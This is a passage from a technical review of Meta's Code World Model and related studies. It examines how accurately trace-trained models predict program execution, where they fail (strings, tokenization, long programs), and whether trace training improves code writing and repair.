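The ablation had no variant with agent sessions but no traces, so the traces may have contributed to the 22.1% in combination with the sessions. It also left out reinforcement learning, so it did not test Meta's main hope for world-model data, which is that a model will learn faster at that stage if it can already predict how its environment behaves.

*CWM* concludes that execution traces and executable environments "can be directly beneficial for downstream task performance". This conclusion is reasonable for the agent sessions, but it holds for traces only if predicting a function's input or output counts as a downstream task.

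### How accurate the predicted traces are

Meta tested the full 32-billion-parameter CWM on CruxEval-O in four ways. CWM was right 66.6% of the time when it answered without intermediate steps, and 87.7% when it wrote a full trace. Reasoning in ordinary language raised accuracy to 94.3%, but used an average of 1,164 tokens, against 497 for a trace. When CWM used the trace format but skipped the steps and predicted the return value directly, it was right 58.1% of the time.

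Before reinforcement learning, full traces scored 87.3% and reasoning in ordinary language scored 83.3%. Reinforcement learning then raised the reasoning score by 11 points and the trace score by less than half a point, as one would expect from a stage that rewarded solutions and gave no credit for predicting the environment.

In a second analysis, Meta compared CruxEval with validation examples from its own function data. Predicted traces were in the correct format more than 99% of the time on both. The other results were less uniform:

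| Share correct (%) | CruxEval | Meta's function data |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 88.0 | 94.4 |
| States | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| Source lines | 96.5 | 98.0 |

CWM gave the wrong output about twice as often on CruxEval as on functions from its own data source, 12.0% against 5.6%. Coverage shift could explain the gap, but so could a difference in difficulty between the two sets. Meta does not report how many steps each set requires or what types of values it contains. Rahmani found that strings are the weak point, so a larger share of strings in CruxEval could also account for part of the gap.

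CWM got individual states right about equally often on both sets, so errors in those states can't explain the difference in outputs. Some of the difference probably comes from choosing the wrong next line, which CWM did more often on CruxEval.

The state scores also make failed traces look better than they are. On CruxEval, an average of 3.1% of the states in a trace were wrong, but 12% of the traces ended in a wrong output. Even if all the wrong states were in the failed traces, only about a quarter of the states in those traces would be wrong, so someone who checked a few random steps of a failed trace could easily find no errors.

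In one of Meta's examples, a single error made the final output wrong. A line of the program finds the position of the letter "o" in "hosu", subtracts a third of the word's length, rounded down, and takes the larger of the result and zero. CWM wrote 1 instead of the correct value, 0. Every later step followed correctly from the 1, so the trace ended with the function returning "osu" instead of "hosu". CWM got the right answer when it reasoned in ordinary language, because it worked through the calculation piece by piece. The trace format had required it to complete the whole line in one step.

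Tracing can also succeed where reasoning in ordinary language fails. In another example, a program inserts elements into a list while looping over it, and CWM's trace followed every change correctly. When CWM reasoned in ordinary language, it wrote out the list correctly after three insertions but then took a 3 from a position that held a 1. Meta's researchers suggest combining the two methods and show an early prototype in which CWM reasons first and then checks its answer with a trace.

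In *Code World Model*, Kahn said that CWM can trace a function "with very, very high accuracy". Meta's figures support this for short functions, but the average CruxEval trace is only 497 tokens long, or about 20 steps. If every step carried the same independent risk of error, a success rate of 88% over 20 steps would fall to about 28% over 200 steps.

### Programs that never stop

Meta also tested whether CWM could judge if a program always finishes. No finite trace can prove that a program runs forever, so this test goes beyond what the training traces show directly. The researchers used a language model to translate C programs from established collections into Python, then checked by hand that each translation still matched its label as always finishing or not. The final set had 115 programs that always finish and 115 that don't. For those that don't, CWM also had to name an input that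 would make the program run forever.

CWM scored 94% with reasoning but only 37% without any intermediate steps, below the 50% it would have scored by answering "always stops" every time. Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, also scored about 94% with reasoning and did better than CWM without it. This comparison gives little support to Kahn's suggestion that simulating execution could help with termination problems.

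Meta's researchers had expected the task to be hard, and they advise caution about the result. The programs are small and self-contained. A program counts as endless if it is labeled that way and runs for more than five seconds on the chosen input, so the scoring can be too generous. In real software, loops that stop outnumber those that don't by hundreds or thousands to one.

The last point is a coverage shift, and it could make a 94% score far less useful. Suppose one loop in 1,000 never stops, and CWM misclassifies 6% of the loops that stop and 6% of those that don't. It would then raise about 60 false alarms for each loop that never stops. Running the program on the input in CWM's answer would expose most of the false alarms, but a major reason to have a world model is to avoid such runs.

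### The limits Meta states

Meta released CWM for noncommercial research, says it is unsuitable for production, and has not evaluated it in real-world use. *CWM* leaves traces of other programming languages to future work, along with planning and reliable ways to apply the model's knowledge to other tasks. The researchers compare code world models to language models before chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning. They think the capabilities are already there, but that researchers have yet to find out how to use them.

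## Controlled tests of Meta's Code World Model: strings, long programs and invented steps

Meta's averages don't show which operations CWM gets wrong or how its accuracy changes as programs grow longer. To study both, in February 2026 Rahmani, then at Microsoft Research, had CWM write full traces for two existing benchmarks, and then for small artificial programs that isolate one possible cause of failure at a time.

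### Strings fail most often

On CruxEval-O, CWM got 85.0% of the outputs right, slightly below the 88% Meta reported. The second benchmark, HumanEval, normally tests whether a model can write code that passes unit tests. Rahmani instead gave CWM finished code and asked for the results of 723 function calls, and CWM scored 91.4%.

CWM gave 114 wrong answers on CruxEval-O, not counting traces that ran out of space. The correct output was a string (a piece of text) in 73% of these errors, although strings made up only 46% of all outputs. CWM was therefore wrong on about 22% of strings and 7% of other outputs. On HumanEval, it was wrong on about 11% of strings and 3% of other outputs. If CWM had been as accurate on strings as on other outputs, its CruxEval-O score would have been about 92%.

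The wrong answers tend to look plausible. One program should strip certain characters from the end of a string and return "XQuery 2.", but CWM gave "XQuery 2.2". Another collects the digits of a string in reverse order and should return "641524", but CWM gave "61452".

The type of the output is only a rough guide to the cause of an error, though. One of the failed programs removes items from a list while looping over it. It counts as a string failure because it returns a string, but the difficult part is the loop. Another program searches a string for repeated characters but returns a number, so it doesn't count as a string failure. The share of failures caused by string handling could therefore be higher or lower than 73%.

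### Traces that run out of space

Rahmani gave CWM at most 8,000 tokens per program on these benchmarks, and some traces were truncated because they hit this limit before the program returned. (Rahmani's companion post gives the limit as 32,000.) This happened to six CruxEval-O programs and about 30 from HumanEval, where truncation accounts for nearly half of all failures.

By Meta's count, a state and a source line in a CruxEval trace together take about 23 tokens. With markers added, the 8,000-token limit allows roughly 300 steps. A program that compares every character of a 30-character string with itself and all later ones makes 465 comparisons, so its trace can't fit even if CWM gets every step right. CWM can handle much longer traces, so a higher limit would let some of these traces fit, but it would take more compute.

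Rahmani attributes truncation to the number of tokens needed to write out every state, not to mistakes in execution. At least one of the examples doesn't fit this account. The program loops over a slice of a list while inserting elements into the list. Rahmani describes it as an infinite loop, but in Python a slice is a copy, so the insertions don't lengthen the loop, and the program soon returns a list of three numbers. CWM must have made a mistake before it ran out of space, so more tokens would not have helped. The companion post reports 17 more CruxEval-O programs in which CWM lost track of a loop or counter without reaching the token limit.

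### Characters inside tokens

Rahmani attributes the string errors to tokenization, the step that cuts text into the pieces a language model processes. CWM uses the Llama 3 tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 ordinary tokens. Byte-pair encoding builds this vocabulary by repeatedly merging neighboring pieces of text that often occur together. The model receives a number for each token instead of its characters, so it has to learn from its training data which characters each number stands for.

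The same characters can also end up in different tokens, depending on their neighbors. One CruxEval-O program splits the string "a-.-.b" at each separator "-.". The two separators are adjacent, so the correct result has three pieces: "a", an empty string and "b". CWM gave "a", "-" and "b".

By itself, "-." is a single token, number 14863. In the longer string, the tokenizer divides the six characters into five tokens: "a", "-", ".-", "." and "b". Each separator is split across two tokens, so token 14863 doesn't appear. Rahmani concludes that CWM can't locate the separator at the level of tokens.

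But if CWM had found no separator, it would most naturally have returned the whole string in one piece. Instead, it returned three pieces and got only the middle one wrong. A second example fits the explanation even less well. The program searches " BaB " for " B ", with a space on either side of the letter. Neither the pattern nor its first token occurs in the longer string, so a search for matching tokens would have given the right answer, −1 for "not found". CWM answered 1. The examples suggest that CWM handles the characters inside its tokens unreliably, but not that it fails by looking for a token that isn't there.

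The tokenizer also can't be an absolute barrier. CWM uses the same tokenizer when it reasons in ordinary language, and in Meta's tests it did better that way than with traces, perhaps because it could spell a string out first.

### Nested string functions

To separate the effect of strings from that of program structure, Rahmani nested small functions inside one another, so that each received the result of the one before. These programs had no loops or branches outside the functions. For seven kinds of data (Booleans, bitwise operations, arithmetic, single characters, lists, sets and dictionaries), CWM got all 10 test programs right with five functions nested.

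Rahmani first tested CWM on 25 string functions one at a time, with 10 samples each, and kept the 15 on which it scored at least 90%. CWM averaged 95.3% on those 15. If it had the same independent chance of success on each function when they were nested, it would get five nested functions right about 79% of the time (0.953⁵), but it did so only 25% of the time.

| Functions nested | Expected from single functions (%) | Observed (%) |
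|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 | 75 |
| 3 | 87 | 58 |
| 4 | 82 | 39 |
| 5 | 79 | 25 |

Each observed figure comes from 100 programs, so chance can't explain a gap of this size. Accuracy on each function seems to fall as nesting gets deeper. The observed 75% for two nested functions would require 87% accuracy on each, but the observed 25% for five would require only 76%, so a lower but constant accuracy wouldn't fit both figures.

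Part of the gap comes from how Rahmani chose the functions. A function that CWM really gets right 80% of the time still has a 38% chance of scoring 9 or 10 out of 10, so some of the 15 were probably harder than they looked. This would lower the expected figures, but it wouldn't make CWM less accurate on the later functions than on the earlier ones.

A better explanation for the decline is that the inputs change as the program runs. In one test program, the first function puts a hyphen between all the characters of "qgjucy", which gives "q-g-j-u-c-y". The next function receives a string almost twice as long, which the tokenizer splits differently. Other functions repeat a string several times or move every letter along the alphabet. Later functions therefore work on longer and stranger text than they did when Rahmani tested them alone, which is a coverage shift within a single program. Rahmani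 gives a similar but narrower explanation, that each transformation can disturb the whole sequence of tokens and make the next prediction less reliable.

Some of the failures on nested string programs may also be unfinished traces. These programs had a limit of 4,000 tokens, half that of the other data types, and several of the string functions loop over characters, which lengthens the trace. Rahmani doesn't count truncated traces separately for this test.

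The gap between 100% on the other data types and 25% on strings may also partly reflect how difficult the functions were. Some of the Boolean functions return their input unchanged, and there are only two possible answers. The arithmetic functions do things like double a number or drop its sign. The candidate string functions included some that rewrite every letter and one that tries combinations of changes until the string contains a digit. A fairer test would apply the same operation, such as a rotation, to a string and to a list of its characters. If CWM succeeded with the list and failed with the string, there would be much stronger evidence that the tokenizer is responsible.

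### Rewriting programs and reading bytes

When a line of code contains several operations, the trace records only their combined result. Rahmani tried to expose the missing values by using an automatic tool to split up these lines. For example, `output.append((nums.count(n), n))` became three lines that store the count, store the pair and append it. The tool also replaced some string searches with loops that compare one character at a time. Rahmani ran both versions of every program to check that they gave the same output.

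Rewriting the programs raised CWM's CruxEval-O score by 5.4 points to 90.4%, correcting about 43 of its 120 failures. The gain was 0.6 points on HumanEval and 3 to 5 points on the nested string functions, so hidden intermediate values explain only a small part of CWM's difficulty with nesting.

Even these gains are probably overstated. Rahmani rewrote only the programs that CWM had failed, so the score could not go down. Rewriting makes traces longer, so CWM might have failed some programs it originally got right if those had been rewritten too. Rahmani also did not report how many of the failed programs CWM would have got right on a second attempt without rewriting. Someone who uses CWM to avoid running programs doesn't know which predictions are wrong, so they would have to rewrite every program.

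The character loops replace only searches for a single character, so they don't cover the "-." example. For long strings, they add so many steps that the trace may run out of space. Rahmani presents the rewriting as a way to diagnose errors, not as a practical fix.

A more thorough remedy is to drop the tokenizer and let the model read bytes, the basic units in which computers store text. Each letter or punctuation mark in ordinary Python code takes one byte, so "-." would always be the same two bytes. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting an existing 27-billion-parameter model to byte input. On tasks with Chinese characters, the model's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 64.0% when it answered directly, but only from 87.8% to 89.1% when it could reason first.

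The direct answers remained poor on tasks that depend on position, such as counting or reversing characters. The original model scored between 6% and 23% on these tasks, and the byte model between 25% and 37%. Reversing and slicing are among the string operations CWM gets wrong, so byte input might remove only some of its errors.

*Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compares a byte model with one that uses ordinary tokens, each with 350 million parameters. The byte model was better at manipulating characters after both had the same fine-tuning, but the token model was better at recalling facts and, when both read the same stretches of text, at predicting code. Some byte models save computation by processing bytes in groups. According to *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026), models that work on single bytes throughout are best at understanding characters,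 but take substantially more computation to train and run.

The extra length may be the biggest drawback for a trace-trained model. The converted model's answers took two to four times as many units as before. At that rate, 8,000 units would hold only 75 to 150 steps of a trace instead of 300, so fixing the string errors this way would cause more truncation.

### Five variables and 128 shuffles

The long-program test avoids strings altogether. Rahmani adapted it from Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, a paper that Rahmani also worked on. A program gives five variables their starting values and then repeatedly rearranges them:

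```python
v, w, x, y, z = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
v, w, x, y, z = x, z, w, v, y
v, w, x, y, z = z, w, x, y, v
```

Python reads all the values on the right before it changes any variable on the left, so after the second line `v` to `z` hold 3, 5, 2, 1 and 4. The third line swaps the first and last values, which gives 4, 5, 2, 1 and 3. There are 120 ways to rearrange five values, and each command applies one of them. The test programs had 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 commands, and CWM had to get all five final values right.

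CWM's prompt contained the full program, which had no loops or branches, so at each step CWM only had to copy the next line and write down its effect. Its accuracy still fell steeply as programs got longer and, according to the companion post, was 0% on programs with 64 or more commands.

Rahmani inspected the failures and found that CWM's first mistake was typically in copying a line of the program. In one example, the variables `a`, `b` and `c` held 6, 8 and 6, and the next line was `a, b, c = b, a, c`. CWM instead wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b`, which appears nowhere in the program. It then gave the new values as 6, 6 and 8, the correct result for the command it had invented.

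Rahmani then used teacher forcing, inserting the correct command at every step so that CWM had to predict only the values. Accuracy at 128 commands was now 90%. If CWM carried its own values forward through all 128 commands, it made about one mistake in every 1,200 steps, which is impressive given the theoretical reasons to doubt this type of network on this task.

The two accounts of the experiment differ on what was replaced, however. Rahmani's paper describes replacing only the commands, while the companion post describes also restoring the correct values after each command. If the post is right, CWM never had to carry its values through more than one step, so the test doesn't show that it could. Teacher forcing would also have corrected both wrong commands and wrong values, so the claim that most failures start with a wrong command would rest on inspection of the traces, for which Rahmani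 gives no count.

Rahmani doesn't explain why CWM fails to copy a line that is in front of it. It may lose its place in the program. If the commands are chosen at random from the 120, a given command in a program of 128 has about a 65% chance of appearing elsewhere in it, compared with 6% in a program of eight. A model that finds its place by searching for the line it has just executed would often find more than one match in the longer program. Similarly, one of the transformers trained on Manhattan taxi rides had a usable map but lost track of the taxi's position.

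CWM seems to invent commands far less often in ordinary programs. In Meta's analysis of CruxEval traces, it got source lines and states right about equally often. Beck and colleagues found that, after further training, CWM predicted source lines reliably and made most of its mistakes in variable values. They tested single predictions, not long rollouts, so they would have missed errors that appear only after many steps. Still, CWM seems to invent commands mainly in long programs with many similar lines.

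The problem also matters less when an agent uses a world model to choose its next command in a terminal than when the model has to simulate a whole program without help, because in the terminal the agent supplies the command. Even for a whole program, ordinary software could keep track of the current line and use CWM's predicted values only to choose which branch to take. Rahmani doesn't test this, but it would be much cheaper than training a new kind of network.

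### Coverage shift or ordinary error

Python's rules stayed the same in all of these tests, so none of the failures comes from a dynamics shift. It is harder to tell whether they come from coverage shift or ordinary error, because Rahmani doesn't measure how often similar programs occur in CWM's training data.

Most of CWM's string errors on CruxEval-O are probably ordinary errors rather than effects of unfamiliar code, because they occur in short functions with built-in string methods, and most of its training traces come from single functions. Some of the methods may still be rare in the training data. For example, programmers seldom use `rsplit` with a limit on the number of splits.

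CWM's decline on longer shuffling programs is more plausibly due to coverage shift, since it handles short ones and few real functions contain 128 nearly identical lines. But a limit of the network itself could cause the same decline, even if the training data contained plenty of such programs. The failures on nested string functions probably combine CWM's existing weakness on strings with coverage shift, because the nesting produces unusual strings. Truncation of an otherwise correct trace involves neither, because no prediction is wrong.

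Someone with access to Meta's data could count how often each string method and program length occurs in the traces, then check whether accuracy rises with frequency. If CWM does as badly on common methods as on rare ones, more traces of the same kind are unlikely to help. Testing the tokenization explanation would require training two models on the same traces with different tokenizers. Rahmani did not retrain any models, so tokenization remains a plausible cause that nobody has isolated in CWM.

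### Fewer states or a different network

An obvious remedy for truncation is to write down fewer states. Beck and colleagues trained CWM on another 50 billion tokens of traces in which one command can jump over many lines, as in a debugger. The retrained model got 77.9% of the CruxEval outputs right when it jumped straight from a function's call to its return, and 83.2% when the command also named the line that returns the result. The original CWM had scored 87.7% with a full trace and 58.1% when it skipped the steps, so the extra training recovered at least two thirds of the accuracy lost by skipping them.

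Beck and colleagues found that accuracy fell as a jump skipped a larger part of the program, and that it fell faster for a small model with 1.8 billion parameters. An agent could write full traces for the difficult parts of a program and jump over the rest, but it would need some way to tell which parts are difficult.

Rahmani suggests that recurrent networks may cope better with missing states. Like the LSTM in the flag experiments, they keep a memory of fixed size and update it with every token. In a linear recurrent network, the update has the form

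Hₜ = AₜHₜ₋₁ + Bₜ

where H is a table of numbers that serves as the memory, and A and B depend on the current token. Unlike older recurrent networks, these can process many tokens in parallel during training.

Siems and colleagues used a linear network called DeltaNet, in which A = I − βkkᵀ. Here I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged, k is a direction in the memory and β is a number that the network chooses for each token. With β = 1, the update erases whatever the memory holds in that direction. With β = 2, it reverses the sign instead. If k = (1, −1)/√2, this gives

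A = [0 1; 1 0]

which exchanges two stored values, exactly what a program does when it swaps two variables. The standard version of DeltaNet keeps β at or below 1, so it can't perform this exchange.

Siems and colleagues trained both versions of DeltaNet and a transformer from scratch on shuffling programs with up to 64 commands. The programs printed some of the values after at most every eighth command, so the networks had to keep track of the rest. Only the DeltaNet that allowed β = 2 learned the task reliably, and it still worked with 128 commands and 16 between prints. The researchers traced this to a single component that nearly always set β close to 2. Restricting β in that component sharply reduced accuracy, while restricting it in any other component made no difference.

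This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the networks had about 280 million parameters, less than 1% of CWM's size, and the programs only shuffled variables. The remedy also doesn't quite match CWM's fault, because it helps a model carry values through steps it doesn't write down, whereas CWM writes down every change and fails mostly at copying commands. Siems and colleagues cite theoretical work in which transformers recall earlier text better and recurrent networks track states better. A linear network might therefore copy a distant line less reliably than CWM, although it might keep its place in the program better.

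Real programs add another difficulty, because the model's input doesn't always show what happened. After the line `if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a`, a good model should give each order of the two values a probability of one half. If the program then prints `a`, that rules out one order, and the model has to raise the probability of the other to 1. A linear network can't do this as part of its update, because the factor it would have to multiply by depends on what is already in the memory. In an example by Siems and colleagues, the stored number halves each time the program repeats such a cycle. After 20 cycles it is below one millionth, and it eventually becomes too small for the computer to represent.

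Siems and colleagues analyzed only two natural ways of storing the probabilities, so their results are strong evidence of a barrier but not a proof. The numbers stay stable if the program often prints its full state. But a sparser trace is meant to show the state less often, and a model that skips a loop to save tokens has to predict the loop's result, which creates the kind of uncertainty that linear networks handle badly.

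## Does training on traces help with other coding tasks?

Trace training teaches a model to predict what a program does. Most people who use coding models want them to write and repair programs, so it matters whether trace training improves those tasks too. In Meta's ablation, traces added 29 points in output prediction but did not improve software repair. Most other comparisons of models trained with and without traces found small or inconsistent gains. The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from models that learned to simulate their own programs before submitting them.

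### Long correct traces, hardly any better programs

In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on traces of about 300,000 Python functions, each run on an average of six inputs. They used several trace formats. One lists every variable after every line, and a compact one lists only the variables that changed. In a third, the dynamic scratchpad, the model sees the program and its current state, predicts the next state and then discards the old one.

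On CruxEval-O, a model trained to give the output directly scored 49.3%. Writing a compact trace before the output raised the score to 79.7%, while using the dynamic scratchpad raised it to 73.3%. The dynamic scratchpad did best on long programs. The model using it made 14,055 correct predictions in a row when simulating a four-bit binary counter, whereas CWM, which keeps the whole history in its context, did badly on Rahmani's longest shuffling programs.

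The counter is an easier test, though, because it repeats the same few lines and has only 16 possible values. On CruxEval programs, the same model got 96.3% of individual steps completely right, or about one error every 27 steps. The run of 14,055 correct steps on the counter is therefore weak evidence about other programs.

To test transfer, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues mixed traces into the fine-tuning data of a fresh copy of Llama. They measured how well it wrote short Python functions (HumanEval and MBPP) and solved school math problems (GSM8K).

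| Traces in the training mixture | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) | GSM8K (%) | CruxEval-O (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 56.7 | 52.2 | 66.3 | 36.4 |
| 5% compact | 57.9 | 52.6 | 66.3 | 38.0 |
| 10% compact | 58.5 | 53.0 | 67.5 | 38.8 |
| 10% dynamic | 53.7 | 53.0 | 65.0 | 38.0 |

The best mixture solved three more of HumanEval's 164 problems than the control did, and the dynamic mixture solved five fewer. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues reported "no conclusive improvements" in coding, which is a fair reading of these results.

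### Three models and five formats

In *Do Code Semantics Help?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, first on pairs of buggy and corrected contest programs and then on ordinary coding data. The control used 12.5 million tokens of repair data without traces. Five other versions added traces, bringing the repair data to between 20 and 33 million tokens. Some listed variable values separately from the code, some described the execution in ordinary language, and one put the values in code comments, as the earlier program-repair method *NExT* (2024) did.

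Wang and colleagues tested each model on three code-writing benchmarks. Only the control was trained on the same repair data without traces. The trace versions scored higher than the control in 31 of 45 comparisons and lower in 13. In seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the best score came from a model trained without traces, but that count includes the original models before fine-tuning and models that never saw the repair data.

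This more favorable count doesn't show that traces help much, because they may only have made the repair data less harmful. Most of the wins came from Llama and Gemma, and the repair data had lowered both models' scores. Llama scored 73.7% on MBPP with ordinary coding data alone and 59.1% once repair data were added, and the best trace version raised that only to 61.9%. DeepSeek-Coder, which had benefited from the repair data, did better with traces in only 5 of 15 comparisons.

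The results on repair are just as uneven. On buggy programs derived from MBPP, the best trace version of each model beat the control by 0.3 to 1.3 points. On a repair test derived from HumanEval, a version with explanations apparently written by GPT-4o raised DeepSeek-Coder's score from the control's 43.9% to 53.7%, and Llama's from 28.0% to 38.4%. On the MBPP programs, the same version lowered the two models' scores by 2 and 7 points.

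A bigger problem is that these models barely learned to simulate programs, which makes the study a weak test of whether skill at simulation transfers. In the main experiments, the models practiced reading traces rather than predicting them, because the trace was part of the prompt. Their CruxEval-O scores ranged from 2.4 points below the control's to 4.0 points above it, compared with Meta's gain of 29 points.

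For two of the formats, Wang and colleagues also trained the models to write the trace themselves instead of being given it in the prompt. On easy problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, DeepSeek-Coder's score rose from 31.5% to 42.0% with one format and from 29.0% to 39.1% with the other, while the control scored 35.7%. But across problems of all difficulties, these two versions beat the control by only about one point.

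### Traces for program repair

Real traces can also go into the prompt of a model that wasn't trained on traces. Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a buggy program and a failing test, with or without a trace of the failed run. The trace helped in two of six combinations of model and dataset, both with GPT-4. The share of correct fixes rose from 49.3% to 51.1% on a Java version of HumanEval and from 52.9% to 55.8% on a set of contest bugs, but fell from 79.1% to 73.7% on students' Python programs.

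On the Java and contest bugs, failed fixes tended to have longer traces. Long traces may distract the model, but complicated bugs could also cause both the long traces and the failures.

In the same study, Haque and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 500 examples from each of two datasets, with and without traces. Both versions repaired fewer programs than the prompted GPT models, but this is weak evidence about trace training in general because the model was small and the examples were few.

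Haque and colleagues also cite TraceFixer, a 2023 system trained on far more examples. It repaired 13% more synthetic bugs than a version trained on code alone, but it struggled with real bugs. The trouble with real bugs looks like coverage shift, since programmers' mistakes differ from the ones researchers insert.

### Models that simulate their own programs

In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what contest programs print. They then had the models use these predictions to choose or correct their own programs, rather than relying on the skill to transfer by itself. Most of the researchers work at Meta, and one of their models started from a version of CWM from before its final training stages.

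The fine-tuning data included about 80 million traces retold in ordinary language, each describing one run of a Python function, and another 115,000 from contest solutions. In reinforcement learning, the models solved contest problems and predicted the output of existing solutions. The reward was +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for an incorrect one.

By themselves, the retold traces had almost no effect on code writing. Adding them to the fine-tuning data of Qwen2.5 7B raised its score on CruxEval-O, which tests predicting a program's output, from 48.5% to 75.5%. On the code-writing benchmarks, its score went from 63.4% to 63.2% on MBPP and from 41.4% to 41.3% on LiveCodeBench.

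The models can use their predictions in two ways. The first is self-verification, in which a model writes several programs for the same problem, simulates each on the sample tests in the problem statement, and submits the one it predicts will pass the most tests. Maimon and colleagues report an improvement over ordinary solving of 2 to 8 points in their results, but of up to 5.5 points in their introduction.

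In self-fixing, the model simulates one program, compares the predicted output with the expected output, and either submits the program or rewrites it. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a person could turn one string into another by pressing backspace instead of typing some of the letters. The model's first program did not account for pressing backspace on empty text, which is allowed. When the model simulated this program, it predicted "NO" for a case where the correct answer was "YES", and it then found and corrected the mistake.

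Maimon and colleagues compared self-fixing with two versions of CWM that answer in one attempt, and with the same procedure using real execution:

| Version of CWM | CodeContests (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's release | 49.0 | 57.4 |
| further trained to solve contest problems | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| further trained, with self-fixing | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| further trained, fixing with real execution | 65.3 | 63.8 |

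Self-fixing beats Meta's release by 14 points on CodeContests, but most of that gain comes from further practice on contest problems. Compared with the second row, which is a fairer baseline, the gain is 2.4 points on CodeContests and 1.3 on LiveCodeBench. Self-fixing also takes more computation, since the model used 3.3 rounds on average and could use up to ten.

Part of the gain from revision makes up for weaker first programs. On CodeContests, the self-fixing model's first program was correct 57.8% of the time, compared with 60.8% for the model trained only to solve problems. Its revisions then fixed 10.4% of all programs and broke 5.0%. Choosing among ten separate programs worked better than up to ten rounds of fixing, perhaps because the model tends to patch its first idea instead of trying another.

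The training problems came from CodeContests, so LiveCodeBench is the better test of unfamiliar problems. The gain from self-fixing was about half as large on LiveCodeBench. But real execution also helped less there, adding 2.8 points compared with 4.5 on CodeContests, so simulation achieved roughly half of the gain from real execution on both benchmarks. Self-fixing depends on the model predicting its own programs' output, and there is no sign that these predictions got worse on LiveCodeBench. A CWM version trained for both solving and prediction predicted its programs' output correctly 80.2% of the time on CodeContests and 86.5% on LiveCodeBench.

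Predictions also remained accurate on programs written by a different model. A version of CWM trained only to predict outputs was right 86.1% of the time on programs by Qwen3-32B, although its reinforcement-learning examples came from two other models. This is a mild coverage shift, because all the programs still solve contest problems in a single file that reads and prints text. Maimon and colleagues leave whole repositories to future work and note that the models struggle with heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers.

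Contest programs usually run quickly, so there is little practical reason to simulate them. Simulating machine-learning experiments would save more time, since some take hours, but these results don't show that the predictions would be accurate enough.

### Has the model learned only the format?

Transfer may be weak because training teaches a model what traces look like but not how programs behave. In support of this, Wang and colleagues found that traces in the training data made models more confident but not more accurate. In Armengol-Estapé and colleagues' work, including dynamic traces in the training mixture slightly improved predictions of a function's output but lowered the score for finding an input by 3 points. A model that understood the function should improve at both.

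In an example from *ExecVerify* (2026), a model rewarded only for predicting inputs and outputs described loop iterations that an `if` statement should have skipped. A reward for the final answer can't detect this, since a model can reach the right output through wrong steps or by guessing. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) therefore inserts print statements into programs and also rewards correct intermediate values.

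*ExecVerify* rewards intermediate steps too, and then trains the model to write code. The trained model was at best 5.9% better than strong baselines on code generation, which suggests that how a model learns execution affects how useful the skill is.

However, trace-trained models do learn something about programs beyond the layout of a trace. CWM correctly simulated Rahmani's nested functions on everything but strings, which a model that knew only the layout could not have done. There must be another reason why this knowledge doesn't improve their code.

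### Is the skill there but unused?

A model can be good at simulating programs without simulating the one it is writing. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues measured code generation without having the models write traces. In the same comparison, even the CruxEval-O scores were below 39%, while a similar model that wrote out a trace first scored almost 80%. CWM also did much worse when it skipped the intermediate steps.

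Maimon and colleagues found more direct evidence in contest problems, which include sample tests with expected outputs, so a model could check its program before submitting it. After further training on contest problems, CWM passed all the sample tests on CodeContests in 73.4% of single attempts. With ten attempts, at least one passed 87.6% of the time. The model sometimes submitted a program that failed the sample tests when it could have written one that passed, even though the problem included the tests.

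Telling a model to simulate is not enough to fix this. When Maimon and colleagues ran Meta's released CWM through the self-fixing procedure without further training, its success rate on a single submission fell by 4.8 points on CodeContests and 7.4 on LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-32B's rate fell further, by 10.6 and 20.1 points. They saw that the models often predicted the output wrongly and ignored the feedback.

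Inaccurate predictions can make a correct program look broken. Meta's released CWM predicted 57.7% of outputs correctly on CodeContests. If a correct program has two sample tests and the errors are independent, CWM would predict both outputs correctly a third of the time. Further training raised its accuracy to 80.2%, which would increase that share to 64%. Self-simulation therefore needs accurate predictions as well as practice in acting on them.

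The form of the trace may matter too. Maimon and colleagues chose ordinary language for their traces partly because models already reason in it. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also turns traces into reasoning in ordinary language and reports gains across several domains. This fits the idea that models apply a skill more easily when they have learned it in a form they already use.

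### Do the tests need it?

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues suggest that knowing a program's state may not be critical on the usual coding benchmarks. A programmer who misunderstands a request will write the wrong function, even if they can trace how that function runs.

Giving models real traces is a rough test of whether predicted traces could help, because a model that doesn't benefit from a correct trace in its prompt is unlikely to benefit from a predicted one. When Wang and colleagues gave models real traces for repairing MBPP programs, scores rose in 98 of 112 comparisons, by up to 10.85 points. On easy LiveCodeBench problems, where the models had to write a program from a description, traces did not improve scores in 36 of 56 comparisons. Repair seems to depend more on program state than writing a new program does, although Haque and colleagues' mixed results show that this varies with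 the model and the bugs.

Maimon and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. Real execution produced only a small gain, so even perfect predictions could have added only a few points. On SWE-bench Verified, where training on traces gave Meta no gain, an agent can run the code and read the result, so it has less need for predictions.

Models may learn a skill from traces but not use it on other coding tasks, the tests may demand little of that skill, or the models may have learned only a format. The evidence fits a combination of the first two explanations better than it fits the third. But the studies use different models, data and tasks, so none of them can separate the three.

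### An experiment that could tell them apart

A better experiment would train three copies of the same model on the same programs and the same number of tokens. One copy would get correct traces, another would get traces in the same format but with values from a run on a different input than the one shown, and the third would get only code. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) includes a code-only control, with 3,208 C programs, but a copy trained on mismatched values is also needed to separate the effect of the traces' format from the effect of their meaning.

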